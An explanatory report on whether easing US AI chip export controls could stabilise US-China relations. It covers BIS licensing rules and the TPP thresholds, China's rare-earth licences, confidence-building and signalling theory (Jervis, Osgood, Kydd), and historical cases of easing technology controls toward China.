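# Easing AI Chip Export Controls to Stabilise US-China Relations

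## What do the two countries restrict, and what is a confidence-building measure?

The United States and China each control exports that the other's industry depends on. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. China requires licences to export several minerals, including rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and weapons. Both governments have repeatedly tightened and paused these controls since 2025. Some analysts propose that the two countries relax selected controls to lower tension, often starting with US limits on chips that are better at running AI models than at building them. They present this as a confidence-building measure, a step intended to make a rival's intentions easier to read and conflict less likely, without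 a full settlement.

### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. Chips run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this many times. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs a trained model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips use them to turn a question into an answer, one small piece of text at a time. Most of the arithmetic is the same in both (multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total), so one chip can usually do either job, but some chips are much better at one than the other. Here, "inference chip" means a chip better suited to inference than to training, either by design or because its maker capped its computing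 speed. The two jobs also overlap more than they once did. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that inference has itself become central to training.

### How a US export control works

The legal basis for US chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods and technologies, the Commerce Control List. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the reason BIS controls it and the destination country.

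US export controls apply to foreign-made goods if they contain more than a minimal share of US content, and in some cases if they were made using US technology or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence before it is shipped to Shanghai.

BIS reviews each application under a policy that it announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials judge the application on its facts. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably without changing the list of controlled items. In January 2026, for example, it moved Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on condition that a laboratory in the United States test the chips first. Officials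 have discretion under either policy. BIS has sometimes approved exports to Chinese firms despite a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), and it can still reject an application under case-by-case review.

Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US government considers involved, or likely to become involved, in activities against its national security or foreign policy interests, and exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods. The terms vary by firm. For SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, the licensing guidance restricted technology for making chips at 10 nanometres and below (the more advanced generations) and called for case-by-case review of older technology.

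The list restricts companies by name, so a listed company can sometimes avoid the restrictions by using a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which also applied the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reports that BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

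### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Before 2022, US controls on Chinese computing mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on a whole class of advanced chips, and the computers that contain them, for buyers anywhere in China. It also restricted goods destined for Chinese supercomputers, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. BIS justified the controls by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology supports military modernisation.

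A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated its purpose in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wrote that the chips mattered because they support work on weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and because AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of all these. BIS referred to China's "development and deployment" of such models. Deployment is largely inference, so the official rationale was never limited to training, and a proposal to exempt inference chips has to address the concern about deployment too.

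The 2023 rule was largely a repair. Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the 2022 limits, and BIS responded with a new yardstick, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which manufacturers count as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Weighting by it stops a chip from scoring higher just by working on shorter, less precise numbers. In practice, TPP is the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits scores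 the same. If a chip gets different scores at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round by buying more of a weaker chip. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that officials therefore wanted a much lower limit of 1,600, but that this limit alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued products. So BIS paired the lower limit with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres (counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs). The Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) pointed out that the main density limit, 5.92, is just under the 6.04 of Nvidia's older A100. A data-centre chip is controlled if it fits any row below.

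| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS allowed exporters of lower-tier chips to notify it before shipping instead of applying for a full licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS applied a presumption of denial to all exports to China that did need a licence.

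Two Nvidia products show how the formula sorts chips. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, long a standard chip for training, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a model's weights and that Nvidia says doubles the chip's speed. BIS counts only "dense" operations, which don't use sparsity, so the relevant figure is about 989. Multiplying it by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The 8-bit figures give the same result.

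The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. This gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), less than half of 4,800 and 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. To avoid the last row of the table, a chip with that TPP also needs a density below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 740 square millimetres. The H20 meets this requirement because it is a very large chip with modest computing power, with only 78 of the full design's 144 processor blocks working.

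Both results depend on a formula that leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, which matters a good deal for inference. The H20 was under the threshold, but BIS required a licence for it anyway in April 2025. The newer case-by-case policy does consider memory bandwidth. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, a chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, would meet both limits.

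### China's mineral licences

China also controls exports through a licensing system. A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled material applies to the Commerce Ministry, which asks who will use it and for what. The ministry can approve the application, refuse it or delay a decision, and a long delay can hurt a foreign factory about as much as a formal ban. The United States withholds a finished product that few companies can make, while China withholds inputs, some of which are needed only in small amounts but are hard to replace at short notice.

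Beijing introduced controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and widened them sharply that October, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. The October measures would have covered far more trade and obliged buyers to disclose the end use of Chinese inputs. The Congressional Research Service judged that this would probably have given Beijing a clearer view of American advanced manufacturing and defence supply chains, and more leverage over them. So the licence is a source of intelligence as well as a barrier. (The same is true in principle of American licences, which tell BIS who is buying chips and why.)

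China has suspended the October expansion until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The expansion covered rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. A separate set of restrictions, aimed at the United States, covers gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which are used in semiconductors, batteries and weapons. The Commerce Ministry has suspended some of these restrictions until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

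### Confidence-building measures, and how easing a control differs

The term comes from the Cold War, when it applied to military activity. In the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975), signed at Helsinki, 35 states from both blocs agreed to announce any military manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, giving its purpose, the forces involved, the area and the dates. States would also invite observers from other countries, though the host decided how many came and what they could see. The scheme was voluntary. It addressed what the OSCE, the conference's successor, describes as the worry that a large exercise might be cover for a surprise attack. A general who has had three weeks' notice of an exercise, and has an officer there watching it, has less reason to put his own forces on alert.

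Hotlines serve the same purpose during a crisis by letting leaders ask what is happening before they act. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists direct lines for nuclear crises alongside observers, exchanges of data on troop movements and agreed rules for how rival navies behave at sea. It adds that such measures can be formal or informal, and that one state can adopt them alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed a similar channel for serious AI incidents with Chinese leaders, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

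All of these measures work by passing on information, and a state that announces a manoeuvre gives up no tanks by doing so. Easing an export control may also carry information, about how a government weighs trade against security, but it gives the other side something of value as well. If Washington licenses a shipment of chips and later regrets it, it can refuse the next one, but the chips already in Chinese data centres will go on working for years. A buyer of Chinese minerals can likewise build up a stockpile while China's export controls are suspended. The Congressional Research Service also reports that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China, so export controls have no dependable equivalent of the officer who observes a military exercise. A state therefore gives up more by easing a control than by adopting one of the Helsinki confidence-building measures, and it loses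 most if the other side's intentions turn out to be bad.

How much a government risks also depends on what it gets in return, and when. In a goodwill gesture, one side moves first and invites a response that the other has not agreed to give. Austria did this on a small scale in the 1970s. Its military exercises were generally too small to require notice under the Helsinki terms, but it announced two of them anyway, of roughly 5,000 and 12,000 troops, and described this to the United Nations as a sign of goodwill. If a government eased an export control on the same basis, the other government could accept the chips or minerals and do nothing in return.

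In a reciprocal suspension, both sides agree to pause measures they have already adopted or announced. The clearest example is the arrangement of November 2025, in which BIS suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October export regime in exchange. Each government kept the legal text and could reinstate its measure. Since both measures were only weeks old, the exchange mostly returned the two countries to where they were that summer, and it left the chip thresholds unchanged.

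A bargain trades one specific concession for another, often of a different kind. In July 2025 BIS dropped a recent licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Goods could move again in both directions, and each side could check whether the other had delivered. But such deals make security controls negotiable, which some former US officials oppose. Washington had previously refused Chinese requests to bargain over export controls, on the view that controls justified by national security should not be traded for concessions.

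## How could easing a control lower tension?

The case for a goodwill gesture with no promise of a return rests on the idea that rivals can fear each other as well as oppose each other, and that some of their hostile behaviour comes from that fear.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined it as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. In one of his examples, Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. British ministers complained that Germany's new navy could have no purpose except attack. Jervis thought they were partly right, but that they often overlooked what German leaders knew well, that in any quarrel Britain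 could seize German trade and colonies.

Export controls can work the same way. American officials say they restrict chips to keep AI out of Chinese weapons. A Chinese official can see the same rule as an attempt to hold back the whole economy, and may want a licensing system for rare earths as insurance. That licensing system then looks like preparation for blackmail to an American official.

Jervis treated such situations as games in which each side either cooperates or takes the hostile option. Cooperation becomes more likely if both sides gain more from it, if being exploited does less harm, or if each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. Easing a control could increase the gains and strengthen that expectation. Jervis even argued that giving the other side all of a benefit can help the giver, by making the other side more willing to cooperate. In a footnote, he added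 that this argument fails if the benefit makes the other side more dangerous later. Easing limits on AI chips might have that effect, while easing limits on soybeans would not.

He also favoured splitting a large transaction into a series of small ones. Each side can then check what the other has done before going further, and loses little if the other cheats. Export licences suit this approach quite well, since Washington could approve a few thousand chips and wait to see what China does before approving more.

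Conciliation is sensible if a rival is frightened but dangerous if it is aggressive, and a government usually doesn't know which it faces. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s, who had learned from the First World War to look for the other side's grievances, treated Hitler's as limited and legitimate.

### Osgood's scheme

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT, as a way to start reducing tension without a treaty. He thought of it as an arms race in reverse. One side takes a small conciliatory step and invites the other to respond, and if it does, the steps grow. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the original book, while Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, lists ten. Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear nonproliferation researcher, notes that by 1980 he put much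 more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

Osgood was thinking about nuclear weapons, but most of his rules also apply to trade. Suppose Washington tried them by licensing a modest quantity of a chip it currently refuses to sell to China.

Washington would announce the step in advance and describe it as part of a deliberate policy of lowering tension. Otherwise Beijing might attribute the licences to lobbying by Nvidia. The announcement would also invite China to reciprocate, without specifying how. Osgood insisted on leaving this open because a precise request sounds like a demand, and a demand implies punishment if the other side refuses. He believed that reciprocating voluntarily does the most to change an opponent's attitude. China could respond by speeding up rare-earth licences or by doing something unrelated to trade.

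Washington would then issue the licences on the date it had announced, whether or not Beijing had promised anything. If China did not respond, Washington would keep taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time, and would take larger ones only after a genuine response. Osgood compared this to steadily pounding on a nail. He admitted that persisting without an answer "raises the hackles of most military men".

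To limit the danger, no step may reduce the state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack or respond to a conventional one. The state should spread its steps across different fields and regions so that it does not weaken any one position much, and the other side should be able to verify them. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes the steps Osgood wanted as small and reversible enough to leave US security intact. For an export control, this would mean keeping the other controls in force and reserving the right to refuse the next licence.

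Chips are hard to take back once delivered, so exporting them does not fit well with the requirement that concessions be reversible. Continuing without a response from China makes the problem worse, because each shipment gives China more chips, whereas ten unanswered speeches do the US little more harm than one.

Osgood also argued that a government cannot mix conciliation with threats, because each makes the other hard to believe. He wanted leaders to signal the change of policy clearly at the start and then control it as tightly as they would a war. This would be hard for Washington, because the Commerce Department can ease a chip rule in the same month that another agency or Congress proposes a new restriction on China. Finally, Osgood warned that if a government opens with a large and sudden concession, its opponent may take it as a sign of lost confidence and push harder.

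### Tit-for-tat and the laboratory tests

The best-known alternative to GRIT is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A tit-for-tat player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. The strategy won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

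Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation well but is poor at restarting it. If two tit-for-tat players have both just defected, each copies the other and they defect forever. If only one of them defects, perhaps by mistake, they take turns punishing each other. After years of controls and counter-controls, the two governments are long past the first move, when tit-for-tat would have them cooperate. Osgood designed GRIT for this kind of deadlock, but the side using it must put up with some exploitation while it waits for the other to reciprocate.

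Psychologists compared the two strategies in laboratory games, usually with volunteers playing an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one of four strategies. The GRIT opponent stated its general intent, announced its specific choices and retaliated to some extent if the volunteers exploited it. Another opponent made deceitful announcements, a third played tit-for-tat without announcements, and the fourth cooperated half the time. GRIT produced the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. In the final ten rounds, all four opponents cooperated consistently and made no announcements, and by the end GRIT's advantage had vanished.

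The comparison with tit-for-tat is not quite fair because only the GRIT player could talk, which may explain some of its advantage. That would still be useful to know, since a government can easily announce and explain a step, but we would learn little from it about whether persistence helps.

A later experiment looked at people who are not inclined to cooperate. *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) classified 87 volunteers as cooperators or competitors. Each played ten rounds against an opponent that cooperated half the time, then ten more in which the opponent used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. The failure of unconditional cooperation is the result most relevant to export controls, because it suggests that generosity alone is not enough. An opponent also seems to need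 an explanation of the generosity, and perhaps a sign that it has limits.

Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, by the psychologist Marc Pilisuk, describes a similar test using a simulated arms race in which players could choose how far to cooperate. Small conciliatory moves, honestly announced in advance, did better than tit-for-tat or leaving pairs of players to themselves. In *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, Patchen (1987) reviewed such experiments along with studies of relations between states. He found support in both for generally reciprocating and using unilateral gestures to break a deadlock.

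The laboratory evidence favours Osgood, but it comes from games, where gestures are easier to make than between governments. A volunteer who loses a round loses only a few points, and both players start the next round as strong as before. Players don't answer to a legislature or have several ministries making moves at once. The games also include nothing like a chip, which would help the player who received it play better in every later round.

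### When does a gesture carry information?

Osgood relied on openness and persistence to win over a suspicious opponent. Later theorists asked when a rational opponent should change its mind. The political scientist Andrew Kydd answered with the costly signal, an action that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. He concluded in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

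A small calculation shows why the behaviour of the untrustworthy state matters so much. Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that the United States would accept coexistence with China and a 60% chance that it is hostile. A United States that accepts coexistence would ease a certain chip control with probability 0.8, and a hostile one would ease it with probability 0.6. Washington then eases the control. Beijing's new estimate is the chance that the United States accepts coexistence and eases, divided by the chance that it eases at all:

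(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 47%

If a hostile United States would ease the control with a probability of only 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. Beijing learns far more in this case, even though the chips and the announcement are the same. The table adds two other cases and shows what Beijing should conclude if Washington leaves the control in place.

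| Chance that a hostile US would ease | Beijing's estimate of coexistence if the US eases | Beijing's estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 47% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 13% |

In the top row, Beijing learns nothing because both kinds of government act the same way. The last column shows that good signals have a side effect, because once Beijing regards easing as a real test, it will count a refusal to ease against Washington.

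Whether 47% is enough to change what China does depends on what China stands to gain and lose. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrates Kydd's model with payoffs in which a benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile one would rather exploit a cooperative partner.

| Outcome for the state | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
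| It defects, the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Suppose a benign state thinks the other state is also benign with probability t, and that benign states cooperate while hostile ones defect. Cooperating is then worth 2t − (1 − t) on average and defecting is worth t, so cooperating is better only if t is above 50%. On these payoffs, a benign China should keep defecting if its estimate that the US is benign rises from 40% to 47%, but should cooperate if it rises to 84%.

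Kydd's model has two rounds, and the first works as a test only if its stakes are the right size. If they are too small, a hostile state will behave well in the first round so that it can cheat in the second. If they are too large, a benign state will not risk cooperating. Let the first round's stakes be α times the second's. A hostile state that defects immediately gains only if its partner is benign, which has probability t, so it can expect 2αt. If it pretends to be benign, it gains α in the first round and 2 by cheating in the second if its partner is benign, but loses α if its partner is hostile. Pretending stops being worthwhile once α reaches 2t. By the same kind of comparison, a benign state with t below 50% will take the risk as long as α is no more than 2t / (1 − 2t).

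The upper limit is always above the lower one, so some first step always separates the two types. Kydd's 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, therefore reaches the optimistic conclusion that two states that only want security can reassure each other however little trust they start with. But the range becomes very narrow as trust falls. With t at 20%, the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the second, and with t at 10%, between 20% and 25%. No government can measure the stakes of a chip licence that precisely.

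Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other best when the first round's stakes were intermediate, but the effect was much smaller than the model predicts. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, although under Kydd's theory it need not. Yoder and Haynes took this as partial support for "offensive realists", who believe states must assume the worst about each other. Because the United States and China start with little trust, these results are a reason to expect less from a well-designed gesture than the arithmetic suggests.

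### Sales that earn revenue or create dependence

A chip sale is a poor signal of goodwill because the buyer pays for it. A hostile American government would want Nvidia's revenue about as much as a friendly one would. It might also want Chinese developers to keep using American chips, so that Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and Washington can threaten to cut off supplies later. When US officials defend a sale on these grounds, as some did with the H20, they give Beijing reason to think a hostile United States would have made the same sale. The sale therefore belongs near the top of the first table, where Beijing's estimate barely changes.

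A chip sale can even lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States accepts coexistence. Suppose a hostile United States would sell with probability 0.9 because Chinese dependence is so useful to it, while a United States that accepts coexistence would sell with probability 0.8. A sale would then lower Beijing's estimate from 40% to about 37%. Jervis had earlier written that leaders may resist growing economic ties, even profitable ones, because they realise that the ties give others new ways to influence them.

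Beijing can learn more about US intentions from a sale that a hostile United States would have hated to make. The obvious candidates are chips that would really help China catch up, but Washington also has the most reason to withhold these, in case China is hostile. Controls that are valuable mainly as a means of pressure may avoid this problem. A US government that planned to put pressure on China would want to keep such a control, while one with no such plan would give up little by dropping it. Kydd's theory requires this difference, which does not depend on how powerful the chip is.

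### Why a gesture might fail

The simplest worry is that the other side takes the benefit and does nothing in return. Osgood expected this at first, so he designed GRIT to continue without an immediate response. Bidgood cites a harder objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT guarantees good behaviour once the stakes rise. The temptation to cheat grows with each round of exchanged favours. Kydd's model has the same weakness when early steps give up little, because a hostile state would be willing to return them. A Chinese government that answered a small chip licence with a small mineral licence would have shown little more than that it can make a profitable trade.

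A gesture can also look like weakness. Jervis argued that a retreat that would seem normal for a small power can look like an invitation to attack when a large power makes it. He also saw a danger in appearing too eager, because a side that believes the other has little choice but to cooperate can threaten to walk away unless it gets more. An American president who stressed how many jobs depended on chip exports might therefore encourage Beijing to ask for more advanced chips. The risk is smaller if Washington eases from a position of obvious strength and keeps its other controls, roughly as Osgood recommended, but no one can be sure how Chinese leaders would interpret the move.

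Beijing may also accept that a gesture is sincere but doubt that it will last. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis noted, and US chip policy can change without a new law. China would then have good reason to buy the chips while it could and keep building its own. The gesture might improve relations with one administration without changing Chinese industrial policy.

Private companies offer a partial remedy. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect two governments to cooperate. If the changes are costly enough, a leader with good intentions can reveal them just by announcing a plan to cooperate. Applied to chips, this suggests that Beijing should watch whether suppliers reserve factory capacity for the Chinese market after Washington announces a sale.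 The argument is weaker if the firms can easily sell the same chips to other buyers.

In *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that economic inducements between rivals have high transaction costs, since no court can make a state deliver what it promised. Rivals also expect to clash again, so each worries that a concession today will strengthen its opponent in the next dispute. Drezner therefore expected inducements to work better between democracies, or inside international institutions, than between adversaries. The United States and China have neither advantage when they trade chips for minerals.

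His argument is mainly about buying concessions, but its implication for signals is more hopeful. If states that expect conflict are very reluctant to strengthen their rivals, a hostile United States would seldom supply China with anything militarily or economically important. Beijing should therefore treat such a sale as some evidence that Washington is not hostile. This works only for goods that a hostile seller would want to withhold, so a sale that Washington justifies by the revenue it brings or the Chinese dependence it creates would not send the same signal.

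Miroslav Nincic, another political scientist, defended inducements in *Getting What You Want* (2010). He agreed they can win specific concessions, but thought they can also change what the other country wants by strengthening people there who benefit from cooperation. Chips could have this effect in China, where AI companies gain from access to Nvidia's products. But Chinese chipmakers lose from the same sales, and they can argue to Beijing that depending on an American licence is too risky.

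## What do earlier cases of easing controls show?

Governments have previously offered rivals technology in exchange for better behaviour. The political scientist William Long studied when such offers by the United States succeed. *Economic Incentives and Bilateral Cooperation* (Long, 1996) draws on three historical cases, and he also presented the argument in an article that year, *Trade and Technology Incentives and Bilateral Cooperation*.

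According to Long, incentives work at two levels. Between states, an incentive exchanges economic gains for political concessions. It is persuasive if the seller has market power in the goods, both countries stand to gain from the trade, and the buyer thinks its gains outweigh the drawbacks. Inside the buying country, people who profit from the incentive press their government to cooperate. Exporters in the selling country also have a reason to defend the policy. Long considered this an advantage over sanctions, because a country under sanctions looks for ways around them and tends to ignore the message behind them.

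The four cases below test these ideas. Three involve American export controls, and the fourth is an exchange of nuclear cuts.

### Technology for China, 1969 to 1989

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what not to sell to communist countries. After the Korean War, its members restricted exports to China more tightly than to the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957 but adopted a new one covering 42 items in 1969, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), which draws on archives in several countries.

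President Richard Nixon began with something close to a goodwill gesture. In December 1969 he let American companies buy Chinese goods through third countries, and in April 1970 he allowed some exports under licence. He ended the total embargo in April 1971 and two months later published a list of 47 categories of goods that companies could sell. Gong describes the early measures as mainly a diplomatic signal. (Nixon also wanted to placate allies, who resented American rules stricter than CoCom's.)

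The trade measures drew little commercial response. In May 1971 a Chinese trade official was still telling provincial delegates that the American "imperialists" were as much an enemy as the Soviet Union. About forty American businesspeople attended the Canton trade fair in April 1972, and their contracts came to less than 1% of the fair's total. The political response was much larger, and included Nixon's visit to China that February. But both governments also feared the Soviet Union, so we can't tell how much the trade measures contributed to it.

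The larger easing began in 1979. In January, President Jimmy Carter told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that selling an advanced computer would be no problem if the US commerce secretary certified it for civilian use. Vice President Walter Mondale visited China in August and promised to ease controls on several advanced technologies. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and by April 1980 CoCom's members had broadly agreed to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. Computers made up 22% of the US export licences processed for China in 1979 and 41% in 1981. By 1982 the US and Japan were approving computers that Gong considers powerful enough to help with nuclear development.

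The easing went further in 1983, when the United States relaxed its own rules, and in December 1985, when CoCom introduced a "green line" procedure that gave China preferential treatment for 27 categories of goods. American high-technology exports to China grew thirtyfold by the end of the 1980s, according to Aaron Friedberg's *Getting China Wrong*.

Washington's aim in easing controls was to make China stronger, and a former State Department official quoted by Friedberg called the motive "overwhelmingly strategic". Washington did not ask for a list of concessions in return, but it required buyers to use the technology for civilian purposes and barred China from passing sensitive items to other countries.

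Long (1991), in *Economic Incentives and International Cooperation*, judged the programme a qualified success. He thought it had worked largely by creating conditions that helped both countries reach their goals. He also concluded that whether economic incentives are stabilising or destabilising depends on the situation and on how a government carries them out. Conditions in the 1980s were unusually favourable because the two countries had a common enemy throughout the decade.

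The easing stopped because the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, not because of concerns about technology. The United States then suspended licences for satellites and military goods. That October, CoCom cancelled its plans for further easing but left the green line in place, so China kept most of what it had gained.

The United States and China no longer have a common enemy that makes American officials want a stronger China. China was also far behind in the 1980s, and American officials deliberately limited exports to fairly unsophisticated technology. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* points out that the United States and China are now much more evenly matched than the Western allies and the Soviet Union were. Advanced AI chips would help China in a field where it already competes with the United States.

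Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that CoCom, the West's Cold War export control regime, did not stop the Soviet Union from getting key technologies, and that the present controls on China leak in a similar way. If so, easing a chip control gives China less new access than the text of the rule suggests, which makes it worth less to China as a concession.

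### Satellites and missile pledges, 1988 to 1999

In the satellite case, Washington did set specific conditions. President Ronald Reagan decided in September 1988 to let American companies send commercial satellites to China for launch on cheap Chinese rockets. China first had to agree to fair pricing, liability for accidents and safeguards against technology transfer. It also accepted a limit of nine launches for foreign customers through 1994.

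After the Tiananmen crackdown, Congress banned the export of US satellites for launch in China unless the president issued a waiver declaring that the launch was in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued 12 waivers from 1989 through 1997.

The United States soon began using the launches to pressure China over missiles. In May 1991 it announced sanctions on Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan with technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The sanctions blocked export licences, including those for satellite launches. Bush lifted them in March 1992, after China agreed to follow the original guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit missile exports.

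That pledge lasted 17 months. In August 1993 the United States imposed sanctions again because China had sold Pakistan equipment related to the M-11. The sanctions affected seven planned launches. Clinton lifted them in November 1994 in exchange for a more precise promise from China not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

It is harder to say how well China kept the second pledge. Washington received reports of further possible violations but had imposed no new sanctions by the time Congress investigated in 1998. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the administration had reasons not to look too closely. A draft memorandum for Clinton in January 1998 mentioned that officials were reviewing China's transfer of C-802 anti-ship missiles to Iran, but the version he received left this out. The wording of the 1994 promise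 did not cover the C-802 in any case. A state can therefore keep a precise pledge and still sell other weapons that the United States objects to.

Meanwhile, technology was leaking to China through the launches. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. The satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped find out why without obtaining the State Department licences that such help required.

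In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate. The Cox Committee also looked into computers and nuclear weapons secrets, and it approved its report unanimously that December. The report made 38 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee concluded that China's acquisition of technology over twenty years had harmed US national security. The House published a declassified version in May 1999, with separate chapters on Hughes, Loral and launch-site security. The report accused Hughes of deliberately evading the licensing rules, and found that both companies had given China information it could use to improve its rockets and therefore its missiles.

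The companies replied that they had never hidden their help. Some of the fault lay with the government, because the Commerce Department's licences for the three satellites did not require a Defense Department monitor, as the Los Angeles Times' *The System Takes Heat for Possible Transfer of Secrets* reported. John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, accepted in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the unlicensed accident reviews had transferred technology. But he noted that one of the more alarming early claims, that China had obtained American encryption technology from a crashed satellite, was unfounded.

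How much the leak helped China is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records that China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the three failures. That fits the committee's account, but Chinese engineers would have been working on the faults anyway. Loral later settled with the government for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million.

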